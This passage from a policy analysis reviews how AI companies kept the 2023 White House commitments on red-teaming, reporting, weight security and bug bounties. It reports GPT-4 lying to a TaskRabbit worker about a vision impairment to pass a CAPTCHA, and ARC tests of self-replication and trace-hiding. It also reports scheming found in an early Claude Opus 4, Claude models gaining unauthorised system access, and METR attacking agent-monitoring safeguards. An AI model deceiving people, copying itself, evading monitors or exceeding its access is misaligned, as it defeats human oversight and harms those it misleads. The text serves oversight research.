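OpenAI had worked through most of these steps with GPT-4, which it released on 14 March 2023. According to the system card in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts the same month. More than 50 experts, from fields such as chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law and healthcare, tested early versions of the model and later ones with some safeguards. OpenAI repeated the tests as it added more safeguards.

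The experts compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines on questions about nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. In some cases GPT-4 cut research time by several hours with no loss of accuracy. However, its answers were often too vague to use, and the testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances. Another tester connected GPT-4 to tools for searching the chemical literature and checking suppliers' catalogues. The tester used the model to find compounds on sale that were similar to a leukaemia drug, and ordered one. The supplier asked for a university or laboratory address, but the compound arrived at the tester's home.

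OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that most testers had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that the card did not cover custom fine-tuning or image input. It also asked professional forecasters how the release might speed up competition between AI companies. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce that effect, but OpenAI did not wait.

Anthropic had also tested its models this way before it signed the commitments. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), it had people try to get harmful answers from models of three sizes and four types. This became harder as models trained on human feedback grew larger, but the other types showed no such trend. Five days after the White House announcement, Anthropic described another project in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). Over six months, biosecurity experts spent more than 150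 hours trying to get dangerous biological information from its model. They used a version without the monitoring on Anthropic's public products.

The experts found that the model could sometimes produce accurate, expert-level knowledge, though in most areas it did so infrequently. Anthropic judged the danger small but thought it could become real within two or three years. It reported that changing the training and filtering outputs reduced the danger considerably. It withheld the details as too sensitive to publish and instead briefed the government and other AI companies. Commitment 6 has an exception for such findings.

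### The public exercise at DEF CON

The White House also backed a much more open test. Officials announced it at the May 2023 meeting with chief executives, and it took place that August at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, three weeks after the first companies signed the commitments. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people tested models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. Scale AI built the platform. Cohere, Nvidia, Stability AI and Scale AI signed the commitments the following month.

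In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), a White House official wrote that the event was in line with the promise of external testing by independent experts. That is a generous reading, because the commitment calls for "independent domain experts" and most participants were conference visitors, who sent about 74 messages each on average. They could find bias, privacy leaks and other failures that anyone might come across, but they could not replace the months of specialist work on GPT-4. Students from 16 community colleges also took part, and the exercise did bring in people whom companies' own recruitment would probably have missed.

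The 2024 event was less of a spectacle. Participants used an open-source testing framework from the UK's AI institute and practised reporting flaws in a single model, according to *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET found that questions remained about how to do red-teaming and what it could achieve. The commitments had acknowledged this problem, calling the evaluation of models "an open area of scientific inquiry".

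### Following one clause: "self-replicate"

Under commitment 1, companies must give significant attention to whether a model can copy itself. The idea had reached companies' testing programmes only a few months earlier, through a small non-profit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Beth Barnes, who led the ARC team that tested GPT-4, said in the interview *Crash Testing GPT-4* that someone should check whether AI systems are safe before they get access to the internet. Her team was mainly concerned with models that might try to gain power on their own, rather than models that might help a person do harm.

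OpenAI gave ARC early access to several versions of GPT-4. ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. The researchers then investigated whether this program, running on a rented server with a little money and an account with a language model service, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust. To find out, they tried it on separate tasks, including:

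- a phishing attack on a particular person;
- installing an open-source language model on a new server;
- hiding its traces on the server it was using;
- hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs.

The last task produced the best-known result. The model messaged a TaskRabbit worker to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker provided the answer. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), ARC's fuller account shows that a human suggested and helped carry out some of the steps. The episode shows that the model could produce a convincing lie, but it is weak evidence that the model could have hired the worker without help.

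ARC concluded that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating on their own. It did not test the version OpenAI released, which had a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and solved problems better. It also could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task). OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that ARC would need to do both before anyone could reliably judge the released model.

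Four months later the concern appeared in the commitments, and in October 2023 it appeared in the executive order and the G7 code.

| Text | Date | Wording | What it asked of companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 system card | March 2023 | "autonomously replicate and gather resources" | Nothing; the card reports ARC's test |
| Commitment 1, July text | July 2023 | "make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'" | Give it "significant attention" in red-teaming |
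| Commitment 1, September text | September 2023 | The same | The same, but only where relevant to the model's capabilities and use |
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | "self-replication or propagation" | Report the results of any tests carried out |
| G7 code | October 2023 | "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models" | Devote attention to the risk |

The wording became less precise between the test and the policies. ARC had asked whether a model could copy itself, pay for servers, stay hidden and keep running. The commitments mention only copying. Any program that has a file can easily copy it, so a company could test a fairly trivial skill and say it had covered the subject. The order added "propagation" without defining it. The G7 added "training other models", a different ability that might need quite different tests.

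The history of the G7 clause suggests that officials adapted it from a list that companies had already accepted. The code calls only for developers to pay attention to the risk of self-replication and includes no estimate of its likelihood. *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk*, an article in the Australian magazine Information Age, gave the clause more significance, calling the code's warnings a tacit endorsement of the view that AI may threaten humanity as nuclear war does.

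ARC's testing team later became a separate organisation, METR. METR's paper *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) described the full set of abilities more carefully and named it "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning that an agent can acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles. The researchers built four simple agents on top of language models and gave them 12 relevant tasks, but the agents could complete only the easiest. They warned that these results could not rule out the ability in the next generation of models.

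Testing for self-replication remained uneven among the signatories. In the compliance study, Wang and colleagues found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had published red-teaming on every area in commitment 1. That fits Transformer's report that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for self-replication.

In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests skills a model would need to copy itself. It has 86 tasks in 20 groups, including getting through identity checks, obtaining computing power and evading detection. The tracking site TakeOverBench lists a score of 68% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with no newer result for 13 months. Replication would require a model to complete many such steps in a row, so the score is not the model's chance of copying itself in practice. It is also too old to be much use in judging current models.

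### What counts as keeping the promise

Commitment 1 leaves much about outside testing unspecified, as the GPT-4 tests show. ARC was independent, tested an early version of the model and had no say in its release. That arrangement could have met the promise of outside testing for self-replication, even though OpenAI thought the test insufficient for a reliable judgement.

The commitment leaves four practical decisions to the company:

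- **Who tests.** The experts must be "independent", but the text does not rule out testers whom the company pays or whose reports it can edit.
- **How long they have.** There is no minimum, so three days would count as well as six months.
- **Which version they get.** Testers may receive an early version, or one whose safeguards make it refuse the questions that would reveal a dangerous ability.
- **What would stop a release.** No result obliges a company to delay or cancel.

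Test results depend on which version of the model testers get. Testers who have only the public version can learn whether its safeguards work. To learn what the model could do if someone got round those safeguards, they need a version without them, as Anthropic's biosecurity experts had. A thorough programme would test both versions, but the commitment does not require testing either.

### How companies scored

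Wang and colleagues scored commitment 2 on four indicators. All 16 signatories earned the point for joining a forum, but only seven (43.8%) belonged to one that shared information on risks. Nine (56.3%) had shared information with other companies. Only two (12.5%), OpenAI and Anthropic, earned the point for sharing non-public information with a government.

The low figure for governments partly reflects a strict definition. The researchers did not count testimony to Congress. They also excluded the US AI Safety Institute's consortium because they found no evidence that companies gave officials non-public information through it. OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point through agreements giving the institute direct access to their models. Other companies may have briefed officials privately or answered the Commerce Department's confidential survey without disclosing it.

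Companies scored higher on Commitment 6 where disclosure was easy. All 16 reported capabilities, and all but Apple listed inappropriate uses. OpenAI did not earn the points for appropriate uses or limitations.

### Channels for sharing information

Four signatories founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. According to Ee and O'Brien, its aims included enabling "independent, standardized evaluations" and identifying good practice for releasing models. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum has since published technical reports on testing and safety frameworks. Wang and colleagues thought these reports were partly meant to help companies keep their voluntary commitments.

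Sharing guidance was easier than sharing sensitive findings. The Frontier Model Forum took until March 2025, 20 months after its founding, to announce that all its members had signed an agreement to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. That agreement comes closest to the exchange described in commitment 2. Its results are hard to judge because the exchanges are confidential, and companies would not share details of unfixed weaknesses if outsiders could read them.

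In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give AISI access to major new models before and after release. AISI and its British counterpart then tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their launches. According to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, the institutes used the biology benchmark LAB-Bench, the hacking benchmark Cybench and a set of METR's tasks. They published their findings about four weeks after the Claude model's release and two weeks after o1's.

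Testing continued after the Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI. In September 2025, OpenAI said that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. This is one of the clearest public examples of commitment 2 working as intended, though it came after the administration that negotiated the commitments had left office.

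The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) wrote in June that CAISI had voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Commitment 1 also covers bias, discrimination and self-replication.

The Trump administration built on these agreements in 2026 with Executive Order 14409, which creates a voluntary process for the government to examine the most capable models before release. Trump had earlier revoked Biden's order, and CIO Dive called the new one a "striking about-face." It reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had changed the White House's thinking. An earlier document had proposed a review of up to 90 days, but technology executives and some of Trump's advisers considered that too long.

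The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that participating companies may face more probing questions about model design, training data and red-teaming results, and warns of gaps if major developers decline to join. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* predicts that the leading American companies will take part, if only to forestall stricter rules. It says the greater concern is that other developers will soon reproduce the same hacking abilities in models that never go through the process.

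### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom. Nine had already signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Others, such as xAI, Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, had not. Nvidia joined the Seoul commitments later.

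The Seoul text fills the largest gap in commitment 1. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, defining the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable and explaining how it would test whether a model was approaching them. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

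The companies chose their own thresholds, however, and could revise them. In March 2025, METR counted 12 companies that had published frameworks, eight of them White House signatories. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that four of the leading developers had since weakened or dropped pledges to pause. The Seoul companies also promised to explain how outsiders such as governments and academics took part in their risk assessments, but set no minimum for testers' time or access.

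### System cards from 2024 to 2026

Commitment 6 covers "all new significant model public releases within scope" and sets no publication date. The table compares the release dates of eight models with the dates of the developers' own reports and of outside evaluations that METR lists in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

| Model | Released | Company's report | METR's report | Within the July scope if the bar rises |
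|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 7 August 2024 | Probably |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | Same day | Same day | Probably |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | Same day | 4 April 2025 | Arguable |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | Same day | Same day | Doubtful |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | None | Probably |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | None | No |
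| o3 | 16 April 2025 | Same day | Same day | Probably |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Same day | Same day | Probably |

All eight models outperform GPT-4, so the commitments cover all of them if the threshold stayed at its July 2023 level. The last column instead assumes that the threshold rises whenever any company releases a better model. Its entries are estimates because the commitments do not say how to compare two models.

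Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. It called the model its most intelligent yet, and the model immediately topped a popular ranking based on users' votes. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model for safety and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. Google published the card 22 days after the release, and outside researchers called it sparse.

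The commitments give this defence little support. They cover "public releases" with no exception for experimental ones, and Google had already opened the model to paying subscribers and then to everyone. However, they set no deadline for reports, so a late report still counts. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them, and that outside testers, including the UK's institute, had examined Gemini 2.5.

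OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model would not get one because it was "not a frontier model." That reasoning assumes the threshold in the July text rises over time, since GPT-4.1 was far better than GPT-4 but weaker overall than OpenAI's own o1. If the threshold is fixed, GPT-4.1 is the clearest case of a missing report. The September wording would have exempted GPT-4.1 because it was not OpenAI's best model.

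OpenAI had not always applied this rule. It published a system card for GPT-4.5 on the day of release, although it wrote in the first version of the card that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model either. It then removed that sentence. In May 2025 OpenAI opened a web page of safety test results for its main models, including GPT-4.1. The page covers harmful content, attempts to bypass safeguards and invented facts, but it does not replace a full card.

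The GPT-4o delay is harder to defend than the GPT-4.1 omission, because GPT-4o was a flagship product under almost any reading of the scope clause. OpenAI published the GPT-4o system card 87 days after launch. For most of that time, the public had no full account of the reportedly rushed tests.

Anthropic has generally published a system card on the day it releases a major model. The card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, ran to about 120 pages, twice the length of GPT-4's. It reported that Apollo Research, an outside testing group, had found so much scheming in an early version of Opus 4 that it advised against releasing that version. Anthropic wrote that it had since largely corrected the problem. Early access let Apollo find the problem before release, but readers had to rely mainly on Anthropic's own tests of the released version.

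Meta published a model card with Llama 4 in April 2025, but described its tests on weapons and cyberattacks only briefly. Amazon released Nova Premier the same month and published its detailed risk evaluation in July. xAI, which had signed the Seoul commitments but not the White House ones, released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card about six weeks later, after researchers at rival companies had criticised the company. Google, which had signed both sets of commitments, also reported late.

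### Outside testers' time and access

METR lists 15 public evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026. It marks 12 as partnerships with developers, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR evaluated without any company's involvement. The list includes no models from Google, Meta, Microsoft or Amazon, though other outside testers may have examined them.

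In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside groups only days to evaluate new models, compared with several months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. METR wrote the same month that it had relatively little time to test o3. Short tests are more likely to understate a model's abilities than to overstate them, because testers need time to learn how to get the best performance out of a model.

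Access improved in other ways. For GPT-5, OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning traces, the text it writes while working toward an answer. In exchange, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR disclosed this condition and said it did not apply to its other reports. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free access to their models. The commitments do not address evaluators' dependence on companies for access or for approval to publish.

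By 2026 Anthropic was also letting METR examine more than individual models. METR reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, publishing one review in October 2025 and another, on Claude Opus 4.6, in March 2026. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR published its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic launched the model.

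### What the reports disclose

The GPT-4 card already covered the contents listed in commitment 6 in some form, and companies have since gone further. In 2025, leading developers' cards also reported tests for deception, cheating on assigned tasks and whether a model behaved differently when it seemed to recognise a test. They usually explained which of the company's own risk thresholds a model had reached and which safeguards followed.

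Readers still cannot check most of these results. Companies choose the tests, withhold the most dangerous questions and decide how to describe a failure. A card can state that a model stayed below a biological weapons threshold without giving enough detail for another team to repeat the test. Anthropic gave sound reasons for this secrecy in 2023, but the secrecy makes outside testers more important because they can see information withheld from the public.

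Incident reporting is another gap. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, and it later planned an independent review with METR. No commitment required it to publish that account. Action 4 of the G7 code encourages companies to report incidents, and commitment 2 covers risks and attempts to get round safeguards, but neither specifies a format or deadline for reports.

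Commitment 6 applies only once a company releases a model to the public, so a signatory could use a much stronger model internally for months without having to publish a report on it. METR currently proposes that developers publish evidence about the models they use internally, including whether AI agents could cause serious harm without anyone noticing and how much AI is speeding up the companies' own research.

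## Protecting model weights from theft

Even if a company never releases a model, someone can steal it by copying its weights. In commitment 3, the signatories promised to guard against such theft.

### Why weights became a policy matter

Training cost an estimated $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, according to figures cited by RAND (2024), a non-profit research organisation. Someone who steals the weights avoids that cost. The thief needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and computers to run it. Running the model is estimated to cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). The thief can also run it without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and the developer cannot get the copy back.

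RAND focused on weights partly because they are easier to protect than other parts of an AI system. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture, and much of the training data comes from public sources. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, so copying them is slow and easier to notice. If a company limited data leaving its storage system to one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than 11 days to remove one terabyte.

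US officials were mainly worried about theft by foreign states. Ee and O'Brien cite warnings about adversaries such as China from Paul Nakasone, then head of the National Security Agency, and Nathaniel Fick, the ambassador for cyberspace. In April 2023, the White House's chief cyber adviser, Anne Neuberger, met executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies to discuss the cybersecurity risks that AI tools create, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*. By September, the White House was describing weights as "the most essential part of an AI system".

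### The duties in commitment 3

The signatories agreed to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property. According to the White House text, this involves three duties:

- giving access to weights only to people "whose job function requires it";
- running a "robust" programme to detect insider threats, such as employees who misuse their access;
- storing and working with the weights in an "appropriately secure environment".

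The duty to provide a secure environment applies both when a company stores the weights and when it uses them. This matters because a company that sells access to a model has to keep copies on the machines that answer customers' requests.

"Unreleased" most naturally refers to the weights, not the product. Millions of people have used GPT-4, but OpenAI has never released its weights. But the July scope clause covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and its rivals, so strictly speaking, the first signatories promised nothing about the models a thief would most have wanted that summer. This probably made little practical difference, since a company is unlikely to secure its next model and leave the current one unprotected.

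The signatories disagreed on whether a company should publish its weights, and the commitment does not address the question. For a company such as Meta, the duty to protect a model's weights lasts only until the company releases them. RAND points out that protecting particular copies has no value after that.

### Five levels of security

Commitment 3 does not define "robust" or "appropriately secure". RAND published the most useful benchmark for both terms ten months after the first companies signed. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways an attacker could get closer to a model's weights. The experts then estimated how feasible each was for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. The researchers used these estimates to define five security levels, each meant to stop one class of attacker and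 all weaker ones.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Access controls, activity logs, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of all copies, reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | An insider threat programme, restricted interfaces to the weights, two independent layers of defence |
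| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers of defence |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights not in production use, eight layers of defence |

RAND did not intend the levels as a formal standard or a compliance test, and the higher levels are less certain. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from believing that SL3 would be enough against anyone to believing that no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation.

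### Which level the promise implies

Limiting access by job function is the principle of least privilege, which RAND includes in SL1. RAND first includes an insider threat programme at SL3. It leaves insiders out of SL2 and warns that they are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. The commitments' wording on a secure environment could fit any of the five levels.

Commitment 3 therefore implies only part of SL3. The full level also requires every measure in the two lower levels and attack exercises by an elite outside team that can see the system's design and code. A company with basic access controls, ordinary corporate security and a good system for spotting suspicious staff could arguably keep the promise while remaining exposed to a capable criminal group. It would be even more exposed to the foreign intelligence services that Nakasone and Fick had warned about, since SL4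 and SL5 are the levels meant to stop them.

The signatories could not have promised to keep out every state. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable and thought some of the necessary measures might take about five years to develop and introduce. But the signatories could have promised a plan for reaching a stated level by a stated date, which would have given the White House something to check.

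The access duty is also easy to satisfy on paper because it doesn't limit how many people can have access. A company with hundreds of researchers working directly on its weights can say that all their jobs require it. Some experts RAND consulted insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable. As a compromise, RAND proposes software that lets staff run and study a model without being able to copy its weights.

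The report also gives evidence on compliance, because it lists urgent measures that frontier AI organisations had not yet fully put in place. RAND thought most of them feasible within about a year. They included reducing the number of people with access to weights, moving all copies onto a limited number of monitored systems, and setting up insider threat programmes, which closely match the duties in commitment 3. RAND did not name companies, so its finding does not show which signatories were behind. It does suggest that, nearly a year after the first companies signed, the commitment still called for more than the industry was doing. This is consistent with FedScoop's report that a White House official told reporters on the eve of the announcement that the commitments would in some cases change the status quo for the companies.

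### What companies had disclosed by the end of 2024

Weight security was the worst result in the 2025 compliance study. Wang and colleagues scored each company on one indicator for each duty.

| Company | Access limited by job | Insider threat programme | Secure environment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | Yes | Yes | 66.7% |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | 66.7% |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | 66.7% |
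| Amazon | No | No | Yes | 33.3% |
| Google | Yes | No | No | 33.3% |
| The other 11 signatories | No | No | No | 0% |

The table counts Palantir as zero, as the study's text does, which produces the lower of the study's two averages for weight security, 17%.

Only Anthropic described an insider risk programme, in its published safety policy. It got no point for limiting access because the policy discussed access controls without specifically mentioning weights. OpenAI described an internal service that manages access to sensitive resources, including weights. In the longer version of the study, Wang and colleagues note that Meta said it intended to detect insider threats but gave no evidence of doing so. IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce sold security services of this kind but did not disclose whether they used them to protect their own models.

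Some of the zeros are weaker evidence of noncompliance than they appear. For Meta, IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce, Wang and colleagues relied on documents about Llama 3.3, Granite 3.0, Nemotron-4 and XGen-7B, whose weights anyone can download. Commitment 3 no longer applied to those weights once they were public. The companies still had to protect them before release, and to protect any unreleased successors, but a report on a published model is unlikely to explain how they did so. Since Palantir received points automatically, a consistent approach would at least have separated companies that publish their weights from those that keep them private.

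### Whether secrecy is a good excuse

A company can reply that describing its defences would help attackers. Wang and colleagues answer that at least one company met each indicator. This is persuasive for the questions they asked, because a thief learns almost nothing from a statement that a company has an insider threat programme or limits access by job. It is less persuasive as a general rule, because one company's willingness to publish a detail does not prove that publishing it is safe. Companies would have a stronger reason to refuse more detailed questions, such as how many people have access or which systems hold copies of the weights.

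RAND offers a way around much of this problem. It accepts that companies cannot responsibly publish everything about their security measures, but argues that officials still need to know what those measures are likely to achieve. A company could state that it aims for SL3 and let a trusted outsider examine the details. Biden's order provided for confidential reports to officials on weight protection, but Trump revoked it.

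### Security standards in company frameworks since 2025

Since the compliance study's cut-off date, the leading developers have written more about weight security, mainly in the frameworks that many of them promised at Seoul. Google DeepMind's framework recommends protections matched to RAND's levels for models that reach its danger thresholds. In its framework, published in February 2025, Meta restricts access to models in its two highest risk categories and promises to protect those in the highest category against hacking and theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable.

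Anthropic went further in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of rules in its safety policy. It did so as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, including requiring two people to authorise access to weights and limiting how quickly data can leave the systems that hold them. The standard is meant to stop criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies, roughly the outside attackers in SL3, but not states that target Anthropic specifically.

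A week before the release, Anthropic also revised ASL-3 so that it no longer requires protection against sophisticated insiders, including staff with access to the systems that process weights. ASL-3 is therefore weaker than SL3 on insiders, the subject on which commitment 3 is most specific. The change did not break the commitment, because a programme to detect insider threats need not guarantee stopping them. The commitment's word "robust" also leaves companies much room for interpretation.

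OpenAI also appears to have tightened its security. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company had limited staff access to sensitive projects, kept some of its technology on offline computers and blocked outside connections by default. It was reportedly responding to the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that OpenAI suspected of copying its models. Commercial rivalry may therefore have done as much to improve security as the voluntary commitment did.

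Outside estimates of the industry's security level are rough and not very recent. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The speaker said this was a personal estimate and that no company had said so publicly. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, wrote after the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025 that most frontier laboratories remained unprepared for the most capable states. It has convened a task force to help American companies reach SL5. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a newsletter article by multipliercg, progress may be slow because security teams are trying to improve protection without delaying development.

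### Known leaks and thefts

In its 2024 report, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited Meta's first LLaMA model and a model from the French company Mistral. Meta had shared LLaMA with approved researchers, and a copy was circulating publicly about a week later, in March 2023. In January 2024, Mistral's chief executive blamed the leak of its model on an employee of a customer with early access. Meta's leak came before the commitments, and Mistral never signed them. Both models leaked through people outside the company who had legitimate access. Commitment 3 handles this risk poorly because it refers to job functions and insiders.

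Two other thefts involved signatories but, as far as is known, not model weights. In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology. OpenAI had told its staff but not the public. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. Ding had copied the files in 2022 and 2023, while he still worked at Google.

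The short list of known cases is weak evidence that weights are safe. Commitment 3 does not require a company to report a theft, and the public learned of the OpenAI breach more than a year after it happened. Several national security experts told RAND that most of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

Competitors can also imitate a model without stealing its weights by training their own model on its answers, a method called distillation. RAND includes this among its 38 routes of attack, but commitment 3 does not cover it, because the attacker uses the model through its ordinary public interface. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A copy made this way is usually weaker than the original and may lack its safeguards.

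### Outside checks

Commitment 3 does not call for outside verification of a company's security, although RAND expects external reviews from SL2 upwards. Companies can cite general audits, as Cohere did with SOC 2, in which an accountant examines a company's security controls. Wang and colleagues gave Cohere no point for this because the audit did not specifically cover model weights.

METR's three-week attack on Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents came closer to testing one of the promised protections, the safeguards against insider threats. The drafters in 2023 were presumably thinking of human insiders, but IST has since warned that AI models may themselves pose such a threat. A model with access to a developer's systems could in theory copy its own weights outside the company. METR did not test whether an employee or a foreign intelligence service could steal the weights.

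## Paying and protecting outsiders who report flaws

Even a well-tested model has flaws when it is released, and people outside the company will find some of them. In commitment 4, the signatories promised to give those people incentives to report what they find. The idea comes from software security, where outsiders have long tested companies' products without being asked.

### Where the promise came from

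In coordinated disclosure, a person who finds a security hole reports it privately and keeps quiet while the company fixes it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual waiting period as 90 days. After that the finder may publish, so the company has time to fix the hole and a reason to do it quickly. Companies that accept such reports usually publish rules on which systems outsiders may test and what to do if they come across other people's data. A bug bounty program also pays people for their reports.

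Testers also need legal protection. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who accesses its computers without authorisation. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who bypass technical locks on copyrighted work. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research, and the Library of Congress has repeatedly exempted such research from the copyright rule, according to Lawfare. Some companies add a safe harbour, a promise not to sue testers who follow the rules. Commitment 4 includes payments and "responsible disclosure" but does not mention legal protection.

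OpenAI (2023) announced its bug bounty on 11 April 2023, three months before it signed the commitments. Under its rules on the bounty platform Bugcrowd, it paid up to $20,000 for security flaws. It paid nothing for jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) or for getting ChatGPT to write malicious code. TechTarget reported at the launch that the content of prompts and responses was "strictly out of scope" unless it also affected the security of a service. People could report bad model behaviour through a separate form, but OpenAI did not pay for those reports.

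### How a flaw in a model differs from a software bug

OpenAI paid Parameter Labs $5,000 for finding a flaw that let someone read private chats, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità*. Engineers can usually find the code responsible for such a flaw, change it and check that the attack no longer works. OpenAI argued in its Bugcrowd rules that model safety problems are different because they are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Solving them often takes substantial research.

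There are good technical reasons for the distinction. A model may refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next, and the company may change or withdraw the model between attempts, so a tester cannot always reproduce a failure. Longpre and colleagues point out that an outsider often cannot tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter or the user interface blocked it. A company can train the model to resist one jailbreak and still leave it open to a reworded version. The same technique may also work on several companies' models, in which case reporting it to one company leaves the others exposed.

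These difficulties justify different reporting rules, but they are a weaker reason for paying nothing. A company can define a target precisely enough to reward, for example one technique that gets a model to answer a fixed list of forbidden questions. Anthropic and OpenAI both later did this.

### What a company could leave out

The White House text lets companies either set up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for reporting weaknesses, "such as unsafe behaviors", or include AI systems in their existing bug bounties. Only the first option mentions unsafe behaviour, which supports Stein-Perlman's view that a company could exclude harmful chatbot answers from its bounty and still comply.

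The commitment also sets no minimum reward or repair deadline, and it does not require a company to disclose what it fixed. The matching action in the G7 code is even weaker because it makes bounties optional.

### The scores for 2024

Wang and colleagues gave the signatories an average of 34.4% on commitment 4, the second-lowest of the eight. Eight companies scored zero, five got one of the two available points, and three, including OpenAI, got both. If either option is enough, as the commitment's text implies, half the signatories had kept the promise.

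A zero is stronger evidence of inaction here than on weight security, where a company may have reasons not to disclose its practices. Companies have good reason to advertise a bounty, because outsiders need to know about it before they will send reports. Some zeros still reflect unclear documents. Salesforce, for example, cited its bug bounty as evidence that it was keeping the commitment, but got no point because it did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

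Wang and colleagues considered their result consistent with Longpre and colleagues' finding that company policies discourage outside research. The two studies are not fully independent, because Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both.

### The case for a safe harbour

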